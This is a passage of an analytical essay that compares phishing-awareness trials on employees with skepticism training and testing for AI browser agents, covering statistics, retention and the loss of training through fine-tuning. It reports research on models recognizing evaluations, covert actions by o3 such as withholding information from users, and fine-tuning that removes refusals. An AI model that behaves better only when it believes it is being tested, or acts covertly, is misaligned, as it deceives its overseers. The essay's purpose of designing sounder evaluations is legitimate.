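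Hydari and colleagues used two other adjustments. One, called correlated random effects, accounts for lasting differences between employees by adding information that may indicate an employee's usual tendency to click, such as whether she clicked on the first email she received, how many emails she received, and her department and job status. It compares employees who are similar on these measures instead of comparing each employee with her own short record.

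The other adjustment accounts for an employee's changing history. Her earlier clicks and reports affect both whether she clicks now and whether she clicks next time, so they can make the two correlated. Hydari and colleagues estimate her chance of clicking on each email twice, first from fixed facts such as her job, and then with her record of clicks and reports added. They divide the first estimate by the second for each email, and multiply these ratios over all her emails so far to get her weight.

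Suppose an employee's chance of clicking is 12% based on her job alone but 30% once her record is included. If she clicks, this email multiplies her weight in the analysis by 0.4 (0.12 divided by 0.30). If she doesn't, it multiplies her weight by 1.26 (0.88 divided by 0.70). Behavior counts for less when an employee's record made it more likely and for more when her record made it less likely, so in the weighted data her record no longer predicts whether she clicks. Statisticians call this a marginal structural model.

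The adjustments give quite different answers, as the table shows. All the models also allow for which email came next.

| Method | What it adjusts for | How much a click raises the chance of clicking next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw comparison | Nothing | 10.8 points |
| Basic model | Only which email came next | 11.6 points |
| Weights | Changing history | 9.8 points |
| Weights and traits | Changing history and lasting differences | 7.1 points |
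| Traits, without weights | Lasting differences | 1.4 points |

Hydari and colleagues treat 7.1 points as their main estimate and as a plausible upper bound, because a short list of traits can't capture everything that makes one person more susceptible than another. Their cautious lower bound is 1.4 points. In the model that gives the lower bound, lasting differences between employees account for 85% to 90% of the link between one click and the next. They base their claim that most repeat clicking reflects who employees are on this result. The claim depends on the true figure being near the lower bound, because at the upper bound the adjustments remove only about 39% of the basic model's 11.6 points.

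Both bounds also assume that nothing outside the records affects clicking from one campaign to the next. An employee who moves into a hectic new role may click twice in a row because of the role, and the models would count the second click as an effect of the first.

Even a perfect estimate would not show whether the training page works, because everyone who clicked was sent to one. The 1.4 to 7.1 points therefore combine the effect of clicking with the effect of training. If clicking without training would have raised later risk by more, the page helped. The trials by Ho and colleagues and by Lain and colleagues can test this because some people who clicked saw no training page.

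Selecting people for their failures makes it hard to measure the effect of training, even when the training is intensive. Ho and colleagues describe a US healthcare system that required employees to take a course if they had failed five or more simulations in about two years. In the next five simulations, these employees still failed more often than their coworkers. But the employer had chosen them because they failed so often, so the course could have lowered their failure rate substantially without bringing it down to their coworkers' rate.

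### Volunteers who pay attention

Much of the favorable evidence comes from laboratory studies. Ho and colleagues describe some in which university students took a course and then did better on security quizzes or at telling real emails from fake ones. In others, volunteers acted as employees with an inbox. Many of these studies had proper comparisons, and there is no reason to doubt that the participants learned something.

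Laboratory studies, however, test training under conditions that are unusually good for learning. In one study that Ho and colleagues cite, participants spent 15 minutes on the training, far longer than most employees spend on a page that interrupts their work. Participants asked to sort real emails from fake ones also know that some are fake, while employees have to become suspicious without being asked. Employers need to know how much training helps people who mostly don't pay attention to it, which laboratory studies of attentive participants don't measure.

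A meta-analysis, which pools many studies, can't remove this difference. *How Effective Are Social Engineering Interventions?* (Bullee and Junger, 2020) pooled 37 results from 19 experiments with about 23,000 participants, and found that some interventions worked very well and others had no effect. Intensive training did better than light training, and training with a narrow focus did better than training on security in general.

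These results fit the workplace trials better than a single average would. A web page that employees can close at once is light training, and the annual course at UC San Diego Health covers security in general. Four of the five large workplace trials appeared after this meta-analysis, and their roughly 51,000 participants would more than triple its sample. Any new average would depend heavily on the weight given to field trials relative to laboratory ones.

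### Comparing a trained agent with an untrained one

Developers who train browser agents to be skeptical can make the same mistakes as employers. They might compare this year's agent on this year's scam pages with last year's agent on last year's pages. The pages may have become easier, and a new release usually differs from the old one in much more than its skepticism training. A fair test compares two versions of one model that differ only in that training, with the same browser tools and written instructions.

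Nobody can be both trained and untrained when an email arrives, so employers need thousands of people and random assignment to measure the effect of training. A developer can run the trained and untrained versions of a model on exactly the same pages. This removes differences in difficulty and leaves no lasting personal differences to adjust for, so none of Hydari and colleagues' statistical corrections would be necessary.

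Testing both agents on the same pages also makes a small test more precise. Suppose 60 of 200 scam pages fool the untrained agent and 40 fool the trained one, a difference of 10 points. If 30 pages fool only the untrained agent and 10 fool only the trained one, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, compared with about 4.3 if each agent were tested on a separate set of 200 pages. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, the developer should also run each version several times on every page.

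Because of this variation, a developer who retests a trained agent only on the pages that fooled it before training can overestimate the improvement. Suppose each of 100 pages fools the agent half the time. A single run will find about 50 failures. If the training does nothing, about 25 of those 50 pages will fool the agent on the next run, and the failure rate will seem to have dropped from 100% to 50%. The 70% figure from the 20 European companies has the same flaw. OpenAI, which retrains its browser agent against automated attackers, would have this problem if it measured progress only on attacks that had already succeeded. Running the untrained version again on the same pages would correct for the false improvement.

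Developers should also report results separately for pages of different difficulty, since an average could hide a pattern like the one Rozema and Davis found. The NIST scale is a poor guide here because it describes what people notice. An agent that reads a page's full address may easily detect a fake shop whose design would fool most shoppers, but miss something that a person would find absurd. A better measure of a page's difficulty would be how often several models without skepticism training fall for it, based on runs that the developer doesn't reuse in the final comparison.

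Finally, the test should include scams that were not used in training. Because criminals reuse designs, it would be safer to hold back whole types of scam, such as every fake login page or every fake rental listing, than only individual pages. If the training set contains a fake ALDI shop and the test contains the same shop with another supermarket's logo, a good score may only show that the agent remembers the design. The test also needs honest pages, because an agent that refuses to buy anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

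### Recognizing the test

Employees sometimes realize that an email is a simulation. Tóth and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been more cautious because they knew about the exercises. In a randomized trial, this awareness should affect both groups, but perhaps not equally. At UC San Diego Health, only the training pages revealed that an email had been a simulation. Trained employees therefore had more chances to learn what Proofpoint's simulations look like, so part of their small advantage could come from recognizing tests. That is a guess, since the trial didn't measure it.

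There is direct evidence that language models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, which is a bad sign for tests of browser agents because the agents may recognize them.

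Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found evidence that believing it is being tested makes a model behave better, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognizing tests more often.

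Neither study tested skepticism about web pages, and both used models from 2025, so they give no estimate of how much recognizing a test would inflate a current browser agent's score. But a rebuilt scam site may have signs that it is a test, such as links that go nowhere, a catalog with only three products, or file names that mention a benchmark. If a developer rewards an agent for refusing to buy from such sites, the agent may learn to refuse because of these details. It would then do well on the test and still buy from a polished fake shop on the real web.

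Developers can check for this by building honest shops with the same tools as the fake ones. If the trained agent refuses these shops more often than it refuses real honest shops, it is probably reacting to how the test was made.

Researchers could also compare failure rates between runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't. That comparison has the same weakness as the university's click records, because the runs that mention a test aren't a random sample and may involve the crudest pages. It would be better to show the agent the same scam page with benchmark-like file names in half the runs and ordinary names in the other half. If the agent falls for the scam more often when the names are ordinary, its score on the standard test overestimates its resistance to scams.

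## Whether the training is taken in

The simplest explanation for the weak results is that most employees barely looked at the training. Ho and colleagues found that people at UC San Diego Health usually kept the training page open for a few seconds. A trial of a lesson that few people read measures how well an employer delivers training, and language models differ most from employees in how training is delivered to them.

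### Seconds on the page

Over eight months, employees in the four training groups clicked on 15,332 simulated phishing emails, and each click opened a training page. More than half of these training sessions ended within ten seconds and over three quarters within a minute. Only 5.5% lasted longer than 90 seconds. Employees finished the training in 24% of sessions.

| Training page | Sessions that lasted 0 seconds | Median time | Sessions completed |
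| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static, generic advice | 39.7% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| Static, advice about the actual email | 37.3% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Interactive, generic advice | 51.3% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Interactive, advice about the actual email | 44.3% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

Some of the zeros may come from browsers that blocked the timing script, but the completion rates don't depend on it.

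Only people who clicked saw a training page, so very little teaching reached the staff. For every 100 emails the training groups received, about 12 led to a session and about 3 to a completed one. Over the whole trial, that was roughly one completed session for every four employees.

Employees completed 23% of first-time sessions and 24% of repeat ones, so they were not simply tired of the material. Ho and colleagues think people closed the page because security comes second to whatever they are using the computer for.

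Laboratory studies give people much more time with the material. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021), a review, lists one study in which 442 people improved after 15 minutes with an instructor, and another in which 353 children aged 8 to 13 improved after a 40-minute interactive presentation. In a third study, 63 people who had ten minutes with an instructor improved only when the researchers combined the training with a warning. Even the ten-minute session was at least 60 times as long as the median session at UC San Diego Health.

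### Whether finishing the lesson helps

Ho and colleagues next compared employees who finished a lesson with those who received one but didn't finish it. Employees who finished interactive training had 19% lower odds of failing on later emails (odds ratio 0.809, 95% confidence interval 0.730 to 0.896). Finishing static training made no significant difference (1.059, 0.978 to 1.146), and each additional static session an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing (1.185, 1.110 to 1.266).

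UC San Diego Health randomly assigned which type of training page each employee saw, but employees chose whether to finish it, so those who answered every question may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues reply that if finishing merely identified careful people, those who finished static training should also have done better, and they didn't.

A benefit that appears only for interactive training could still be due to self-selection, because the static and interactive pages probably don't select similar people. Employees could complete a static page by scrolling down and pressing a button, but an interactive page required them to work through an exercise, and fewer completed it. The harder task may have selected more conscientious employees.

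Comparing the randomly assigned groups can't settle this either. The interactive groups clicked on 12.0% of emails and the static groups on 12.1%, but at most about one in five people in the interactive groups ever completed a session. If completing a session lowered those people's failure rate by two points, the group's average would fall by less than half a point, which is too little for the trial to detect reliably.

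An employer could also expect a drop of about two percentage points at most from getting everyone to finish the training. If the odds of failing were 19% lower, a 12% failure rate would fall to about 9.9%. That would be worth having, but most of the failures would remain even if none of the difference were due to self-selection.

The static result is harder to explain. An employee can complete several sessions only by failing several times. The model adjusts for the number of earlier failures, but this may not remove the whole difference. Ho and colleagues suspect that the static content may do some harm, since they found no similar pattern for interactive training. Another possibility, which nobody has tested, is that people who click the button at the bottom of a web page because they are told to are also inclined to click the button in an email.

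Hydari and colleagues found something similar in their university's records. Employees who clicked on one email were more likely to click on the next. The increase was 8.0 percentage points for those who spent 20 to 290 seconds on the training page, compared with 6.9 for those who left within ten seconds or let the page time out. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.005), but these employees also chose how long to stay, so it doesn't show that reading the page made anyone more likely to click.

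The design of the university's pages seemed to matter more than the time people spent on them. Clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by about 6.2 percentage points when the click led to a plain page. The increase was about 1.3 points when the page appealed to emotion or to the mental shortcuts behind the mistake, and close to zero when such a page also urged people to report suspicious emails. Hydari and colleagues conclude that better pages can eliminate the increase. But each page was used with only one email, and the university used the emotional framing only with emails that appealed to curiosity. In their data, people who fell for curiosity emails were less likely to repeat the mistake anyway. A trial that randomly assigned different pages to the same email could separate the effect of the page from that of the email.

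### A lesson compared with a warning

The 2024 trial by Lain and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of embedded training matters. It took place at the Swiss company, which has about 60,000 employees, and had nine groups of about 500 people, one for each combination of three kinds of training and three kinds of follow-up.

After submitting a password on a fake site, some employees landed on a training page immediately. Others got an email the next morning with a link to the same page, and a third group got no training. The company also used warnings with some groups, rewards with others, and neither with the rest. In the warning groups, an employee who failed once got an email the next morning, with her manager copied, saying that a second failure would mean mandatory training. After a second failure, another email told her to complete the training within a week. In the reward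 groups, the company gave a box of chocolates to anyone who reported a simulated phishing email.

Each participant received three emails in random order over six weeks, at least two weeks apart. One asked staff to register for new time-tracking software, another asked them to renew their building access, and the third imitated a product that the company sells and uses. The table covers only people who submitted a password at least once, since the others had nothing to learn from. It adds the published shares for two emails and for three.

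| What employees got after failing | Number who failed at least once | Clicked on more than one email | Submitted a password more than once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 127 | 52.0% | 31.5% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 45.7% | 21.9% |
| Link to the training page next morning | 146 | 37.0% | 13.7% |
| Warning email only | 136 | 33.1% | 15.5% |
| Training page at once and warning email | 143 | 37.1% | 14.0% |

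People who received the warning email, which contained no advice about spotting phishing, clicked significantly less often on later emails than people who got the training page. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they submitted passwords. Adding the training page to the warning didn't help significantly more. Rewards didn't change how many emails people reported or how many they fell for.

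Lain and colleagues found similar evidence in interviews with 25 participants, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests. Almost all of those who had seen the training page said they hadn't gone through it. Several had no time, and others closed it once they realized the email had been a test. One remembered that the picture of a fish had been enough. The few who read the page felt they already knew its rules, although they had fallen for all three emails.

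Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a periodic reminder of the danger of phishing, and that its content contributes nothing. The trial only partly supports this. No group received a reminder by itself, because the warning also included a threat and was copied to the person's manager. People may have become more careful because the warning reminded them of phishing, or because they didn't want their manager to get another one.

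The trial by Caputo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the reminder, since its control group got a notice without advice. It found no significant benefit from the advice, which fits the reminder theory, but the sample was too small to rule out a sizable one.

A page that almost nobody reads can't teach much, whatever it contains. The trial's finding about content therefore shows only that an unread lesson helps no more than a warning, not how much people would have learned by reading it.

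### Making the lesson compulsory

If employees don't read the training voluntarily, an employer can require them to. CREST, a British research center on security threats, surveyed professionals who run awareness programs and found that over 90% of organizations use sanctions. Employers typically add training or penalties when an employee keeps clicking on phishing emails.

Lain and colleagues tested only voluntary training in their first trial. In the second, they made training mandatory for anyone in a warning group who failed twice. They found no significant difference between these people and similar people in the control group, and concluded that mandatory training doesn't help the most susceptible employees.

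The published percentages show that this conclusion rests on very few people. In the group that got only warnings, 21 people failed at least twice, and 2 of them failed all three tests. In the control group, 40 people failed at least twice, and 10 of them failed all three. These numbers suggest a benefit from enforcement but are far too small to establish one. Enforcement looks no better than the voluntary page, since only 1 of the 33 people who got that page and failed twice went on to fail a third time. Some participants also failed for the second time on the last email, too late for the course to make any difference.

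The paper is unclear about who else had to take the training. It says that supervisors enforced the training emailed the next morning, but also that training was voluntary outside the warning groups. If supervisors did enforce it, the delayed training is the trial's best evidence that enforcement works, because the employees who received it did significantly better than the control group. But they did about as well as people who got only a warning, so the benefit may have come from the email itself.

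The US healthcare system cited by Ho and colleagues, which required repeat clickers to take a course, provides a larger group. Of the 5,416 employees who received all 20 of its simulated phishing emails, 772 clicked on at least five. The course, introduced after the fifteenth email, had no substantial effect on click rates. People chosen for failing often tend to do better later by chance alone, so the lack of a visible benefit counts against the course, though the employer did not leave a random group of repeat clickers untrained for comparison.

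The evidence on other compulsory training is no stronger. The study by Tóth and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison. At UC San Diego Health, an average of 83.7% of employees were up to date with the annual course, and those who had taken it recently did not do significantly better than the others.

None of these studies measured whether people who had to take a course paid attention to it. Ho and colleagues warn that requiring a course can teach employees to get through it with as little thought as possible. A requirement can therefore raise completion rates without getting employees to absorb more of the lesson.

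### How a model learns from an example

A developer doesn't have this problem with a language model, because a training example changes the model's weights by a calculation that doesn't depend on motivation. Suppose an example shows the fake ALDI shop, and the correct next action is to open the real ALDI site and check the offer. The model computes a score for each piece of text it could produce next and converts the scores into probabilities. Before training, it might give a 10% probability to the start of that action and most of the rest to adding the television to the cart.

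The training program then computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct output. Here that is −ln(0.10), or about 2.30. Working backward through the network, the program calculates how much the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

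The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the model now gives the checking action a probability of 15%, the error has fallen to about 1.90. The developer repeats the step over thousands of examples.

The adjustment is largest where the model was most wrong. The slope of the error with respect to the correct output's score is the probability the model gave that output, minus 1. The slope is −0.9 when the model gave the right action 10%, but only −0.01 when it gave it 99%. A model therefore learns most from examples it would have gotten wrong. Embedded training is meant to do the same for people by teaching them at the moment of a mistake. Every example a developer trains the model on produces an adjustment, so there is no equivalent of a zero-second training session.

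A model can still learn something other than what the developer intended. An adjustment that makes it suspicious of the fake ALDI shop may teach it to respond to the mismatch between the shop's name and its address, which is useful, or to the color of the logo, which isn't. The employee who never read the page, by contrast, learned nothing from it.

### Agents that never fail and advice that has no effect

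Part of the problem with human training can recur in reinforcement learning, where the agent acts and the developer scores the result instead of supplying the correct action. In the training by He and colleagues, the final reward was 1 when a scam failed and −0.5 when it succeeded. A common method compares each reward with the agent's average and adjusts the weights in proportion to the difference.

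If q is the share of scams that fool the agent, its average reward is (1 − q) − 0.5q, or 1 − 1.5q. When it resists a scam, its reward is 1.5q above average. When it falls for one, its reward is 1.5(1 − q) below average. These differences average 3q(1 − q) in size, which indicates how much the agent has to learn from. This is 0.75 when half the scams succeed, about 0.06 when 2% do, and zero when none do.

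An agent that meets only crude scams in training will soon resist them all, receive the same reward every time and stop learning. Similarly, 44% of employees at UC San Diego Health never clicked, so they never saw a training page. The training isn't making the agent or these employees any better at resisting scams, and we don't know whether they would resist a more convincing one.

The formula also gives zero when every scam succeeds. An agent that never checks a shop's address never receives the higher reward that would reinforce checking. He and colleagues rewarded each use of a tool to verify a claim, which should help because the agent can learn from a good step even when the scam succeeds.

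A developer can fix both problems more easily than an employer. She can choose scams that fool the agent about half the time and replace them with harder ones as it improves. An employer who tried this would have to deceive half the staff every month. The developer can also use worked examples like the one above to show the agent the right response to a scam it has never seen, so it doesn't have to fail first. Reinforcement learning uses the agent's successes as well as its failures, whereas employees who ignored a simulated email got no feedback.

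Written instructions can fail in a way similar to a training page that an employee closes without reading. A model can't skip a warning in the text it reads, because the warning is part of every calculation it makes during the task. But the warning doesn't change the model's weights, and if the model pays a fake shop anyway, no error signal corrects it. An agent can even repeat the warning in its written reasoning and then enter the card number. Developers who rely on written instructions therefore have to check what the agent does, much as employers can't assume that a completed course changed anyone's behavior.

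Employees' habit of ignoring their lessons is no reason to expect training that changes a model's weights to fail. The workplace trials mostly measured the effect of a page that people closed, and a gain of one or two points from such a page doesn't limit what a model can gain from thousands of examples that it can't skip. The training by He and colleagues more than halved the scammers' success rate on the Chinese-language tasks, but that result comes from a single small model facing scams in chat, so it doesn't show how much a browser agent would gain.

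## Whether the effect lasts

An employee who reads the whole lesson may still forget it before a real phishing email arrives. But forgetting probably doesn't explain the weak results in most of the trials, because the retention studies suggest that people forget over months, and most of the trials tested them sooner than that. A language model doesn't forget with time, but a later change to the model can remove what it learned.

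### How fast people lose the skill

Kumaraguru, Cranshaw and colleagues (2009), in *School of Phish*, ran a real-world study of embedded training with 515 participants. People who received the training still remembered what they had learned 28 days later. That is encouraging, but an employer that trains once a year needs to know whether the effect lasts much longer.

*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) covered a longer period. A German state surveying office required all of its roughly 2,200 employees to attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial on general security, phishing and passwords. The later test was voluntary, and the analysis covers 409 employees. Each judged 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing. The researchers tested separate groups before the tutorial, right after it, and four, six and eight months later.

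They scored people with a measure called sensitivity, or d′, which credits someone for flagging phishing emails and penalizes them for flagging real ones:

d′ = z(share of phishing emails flagged) − z(share of real emails flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. Someone who flags 80% of the phishing emails and 20% of the real ones scores 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Someone who flags both kinds equally often scores 0, however suspicious they are.

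The gains and intervals in the table are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| When the group took the test | Employees | d′ | Gain over the group tested before the tutorial (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | |
| Right after | 35 | 2.13 | 1.02 (0.56 to 1.48) |
| Four months later | 34 | 1.60 | 0.49 (0.06 to 0.92) |
| Six months later | 37 | 1.46 | 0.35 (−0.07 to 0.77) |
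| Eight months later | 54 | 1.39 | 0.28 (−0.18 to 0.74) |

In Reinheimer and colleagues' study, the effect of training seems to have declined gradually. About half of the initial gain remained at four months, a third at six and a quarter at eight. The paper concludes that the effect wore off after six months, because the gain was statistically significant at four months and not at six. But d′ fell by only 0.14 between those two tests, which is well within sampling error for groups of this size. With 150 people in each group, the same six-month average would have been significant.

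Six months after the tutorial, the researchers gave some groups a reminder and then tested them. A video, a longer text and a pair of interactive example emails each raised d′ significantly above its level before the tutorial, to between 1.6 and 1.8. A shortened text did not raise it significantly. The video and the longer text took about eight minutes. Six months after the reminder, people who had received one of the three successful reminders still scored between 1.8 and 2.0. Those groups had only 12 to 17 people, all of whom had volunteered twice, so the result is promising but uncertain. The office decided to send the video and the interactive examples to all staff every six months.

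Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing awareness and education*, adapted the same material into an online course for students. It took about 108 minutes, and students had to pass an exercise after each of its 12 chapters. They identified 63% of phishing emails before the course, 90% right after it and 85% five months later. Their d′ rose from 1.28 to 2.66, then fell to 2.47, so they kept about 86% of the gain. But the results cover only 16 of the 46 students who started the study, and there was no untrained group for comparison. The students also saw the same screenshots in all three tests.

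The students kept some skills better than others. After five months they still caught every email whose link led to an unrelated web address, up from 66% before the course. When the address differed from the real one by a letter or two, they caught 46% before the course, 71% after it, and 42% five months later. They seem to have remembered to check the address but stopped reading it letter by letter, though with so few students this is only a guess.

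Other researchers have cited these studies inaccurately. Ho and colleagues say that people perform no better four to five months after training than they did before it. They cite three studies, including the two above, but Reinheimer and colleagues found a significant gain at four months and Berens and colleagues found one at five. The third study tested an anti-phishing game, and Berens and colleagues report that its effect was still significant at five months. A later paper by Berens overstates how long the effect lasted, saying that Reinheimer and colleagues showed retention for five months, although they tested at four and six.

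Ho and colleagues also cite a study in which the improvement disappeared after one month. Reinheimer and colleagues give that study's interval as 45 days, and Berens and colleagues say the effect was still present at 45 days. Because these accounts conflict, an employer would do well to check the original study before relying on the one-month figure.

Much of this evidence comes from one research group in Karlsruhe, and the same researcher led both studies. His dissertation, *When Awareness Fades and There Is No Support* (Berens, 2024), gives Reinheimer as his former name. In every test, researchers told people to look for phishing and showed them the link's real address. The tests therefore measured whether people could still spot a scam when asked, which is easier than noticing one during a working day.

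Even so, forgetting is a poor explanation for the trial results, because employees were tested before most of the benefit would have faded. UC San Diego Health sent a new test email about once a month, so employees who had just seen a training page usually faced the next test within weeks. The financial technology firm tested its staff within three months of their course. At the German office, more than half of the initial gain should have remained at three months. If a trial finds a benefit of a point or two, or none, soon after training, the training probably changed little to begin with.

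### Recent training and click rates

Ho and colleagues tested for forgetting in another way. UC San Diego Health assigned its annual course on a rolling schedule, so in any month some employees had just finished it and others had taken it almost a year before. If the course helped but its effect faded, employees who had taken it recently should have clicked on fewer phishing links.

Employees failed very slightly less often the longer ago they had taken the course, with an odds ratio of 0.998 for each further 30 days. This is the opposite of what forgetting would produce. Over 330 days, the odds of failing fall by about 2% (0.998 to the 11th power is 0.978), with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 4%. Even a 4% fall in the odds would only lower a 12% chance of clicking to about 11.5%. The interval rules out a steady loss of the training's effect of any practical size.

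A flat line doesn't show that the course works, however. Suppose employees who never took it would click on U percent of emails, the course lowers that by G points at first, and a share R(t) of the benefit remains after t months. The failure rate is then:

failure rate after t months = U − G × R(t)

If the failure rate stays the same as time since training increases, either people kept the full benefit of the training or there was no benefit to lose. For example, the rate would stay at 10% if training permanently lowered it from 14%, or if it was already 10% and training had no effect. Distinguishing these cases requires a group that never took the course, and UC San Diego Health had none.

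The retention studies suggest that the training at UC San Diego Health taught people little in the first place. People who learned a lot from the German tutorial lost half of the gain in four months, so it would be surprising if a general online course had a benefit that lasted undiminished for a year. But the comparison is loose, because the retention studies used quizzes and UC San Diego Health counted clicks.

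The line could also be flat for two other reasons. Most employees had taken the course in earlier years, so repeating it may have taught them little. New employees could also hide a benefit of recent training, because they take the course within weeks of joining and are overrepresented among the recently trained. At the European companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, new staff accounted for far more than their share of failures. If the same was true at UC San Diego Health, new employees' extra clicks would have offset some of the benefit. The statistical model adjusted for the email, the month and earlier failures, but not for how long someone had worked there.

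### Training that never stopped

Tóth and colleagues present their twelve-month study, in which the failure rate roughly halved, as evidence that training has lasting effects. The study had no untrained group, and even with one it couldn't have measured forgetting, because the training continued all year. Employees received up to ten simulated phishing emails each, a corrective module after every failure, and company-wide awareness sessions in June and October.

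A low failure rate in December therefore shows, at most, that people stay careful while an employer keeps testing and correcting them, not how long they would have stayed careful if the program had ended in June. Tóth and colleagues acknowledge this and leave to future research the question of how long learned behavior takes to decline without reinforcement. They saw no significant short-term change after the two awareness sessions, but they had too few tests to draw a conclusion.

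The same limit applies to *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021), which analyzed a large set of simulated phishing emails sent over about a year. The researchers found that click rates kept improving, and took this as a sign that long-lasting training can help. To measure forgetting, an employer would have to stop training a randomly chosen part of its staff and keep testing them.

### What can undo a model's training

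Because a model's weights stay fixed, an agent that visits the same scam page a year later, with the same tools and instructions, will be just as likely to fall for it. Scams may change in that time, but the agent will not lose what it learned.

Later training can take that skill away. Developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to improve it at a particular job. Suppose a developer teaches a shopping agent to check unfamiliar shops before buying, then fine-tunes it to complete purchases faster. Every new example shows an honest shop where the correct action is to put the item in the cart. The agent still tends to check the shop first, so each example counts as a large error and pushes the weights strongly toward buying at once. The new examples include no scam pages that would push the weights back toward checking.

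Later training can weaken an agent's resistance to scams even if the new examples don't involve shopping. A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so an adjustment that helps with one can disturb another. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting. Unlike human forgetting, it doesn't depend on how much time has passed.

The best-known evidence is about a different kind of caution, refusing harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, removed most of the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. They also fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, without trying to make it less safe. The share of harmful requests that it fully carried out still rose from about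 6% to about 32%.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in agents. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, they fine-tuned models on harmless agent tasks, such as navigating websites, and the models became more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. These models are closer to a browser agent, but refusing a harmful request is different from doubting a fake shop. A developer can infer that fine-tuning may weaken skepticism, but not by how much.

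To keep the effect from fading, developers can include some scam pages in every later round of training, so that the agent loses reward or accuracy if it stops checking. They also need to include honest shops that look unfamiliar, or the agent may learn to distrust everything it hasn't seen before.

Replacing the model can undo skepticism training, just as careless fine-tuning can. The training changes only the weights of the model that received it, so unless the developer repeats it, the new model has whatever wariness its general training gave it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had become less willing to answer sensitive questions, while GPT-3.5 had become somewhat more willing. An update can therefore make a model more or less cautious without changing its name, and customers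 may not find out which.

Employers face a mild form of this problem when untrained people replace staff who leave. It is mild because staff leave a few at a time, whereas a model update can replace every copy of an agent at once.

### Warnings in a long task

Later fine-tuning can't erase a written instruction, but the instruction has to compete with everything else the model reads.

A model decides which earlier text to use through a mechanism called attention. For each new piece of text it produces, it scores the earlier pieces for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. In a simplified case, suppose one piece of a warning scores 5 and every other piece scores 0. The warning's share is then:

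share = e⁵ / (e⁵ + number of other pieces), where e⁵ is about 148

The warning's share of attention is about 7% after one page of 2,000 pieces of text and about 0.1% after 60 such pages (120,000 pieces). Real models have many attention mechanisms and can learn to score an instruction much higher, so a warning doesn't have to fade like this, but nothing guarantees that it will keep its influence.

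In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models such as Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 an instruction at the start of conversations between chatbots. They found that the models drifted significantly from the instruction within eight rounds. They attribute part of the drift to the models' declining attention to the early text.

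Newer models still have trouble with long inputs. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks such as copying text. They didn't test security warnings, so their results show only that a longer input can make a model worse at using what is in it.

A browser agent's input can grow quickly because each step may add another page. Wu and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning helped their agents, but their tests lasted at most 60 actions. An agent that spends an afternoon comparing flights, hotels and insurance may reach the payment page long after it read the warning. Some agents also summarize their history to shorten it, and the summary may omit the warning.

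Developers can repeat the warning just before the agent pays or types a password. Skepticism training may help too, because trained caution doesn't depend on where a warning appears in the text. That caution could still weaken in long tasks if all the training examples were short, so developers should test the agent at the end of long tasks as well as at the start.

### Reminders for people and retests for models

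Employers can counter employees' forgetting with scheduled reminders. The German office's six-month interval is a reasonable starting point, though its data don't show that the skill disappears at exactly six months. A short reminder also takes much less time than the original lesson. Eight minutes for each of the office's 2,200 employees comes to about 290 working hours, while a tutorial of three to four hours for all of them takes 6,600 to 8,800. An employer should first establish that its training changes behavior, because a reminder can't restore an effect the training never had.

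A fixed schedule makes less sense for a model than for people, because a model can keep its resistance to scams for a year and then lose much of it in one update. Developers should retest an agent after every change that could affect its caution, such as fine-tuning, a switch to a new model, an edit to its instructions or a new way of summarizing long tasks. A company that buys an agent needs to be told when the vendor changes the model so that it can retest.

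The retest compares the old and new versions of an agent, just as one would compare a trained agent with an untrained one. It needs enough pages to detect a modest decline. Suppose the test has 200 scam pages, and after an update the agent falls for 12 that it used to resist and resists 4 that used to fool it. Its failure rate has risen by four percentage points, with a standard error of about two points, so a much smaller decline could be mistaken for chance.

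## Recognizing a scam and still acting on it

An employee can remember everything a course taught her and still click on a phishing email because she is distracted. Some researchers therefore treat phishing as a problem of attention more than of knowledge. Similarly, AI agents that identify almost every scam when asked to will still pay the scammer or hand over a password during a task. But they may do this for a different reason than employees do, and may need a different remedy.

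### Busy people miss what they know

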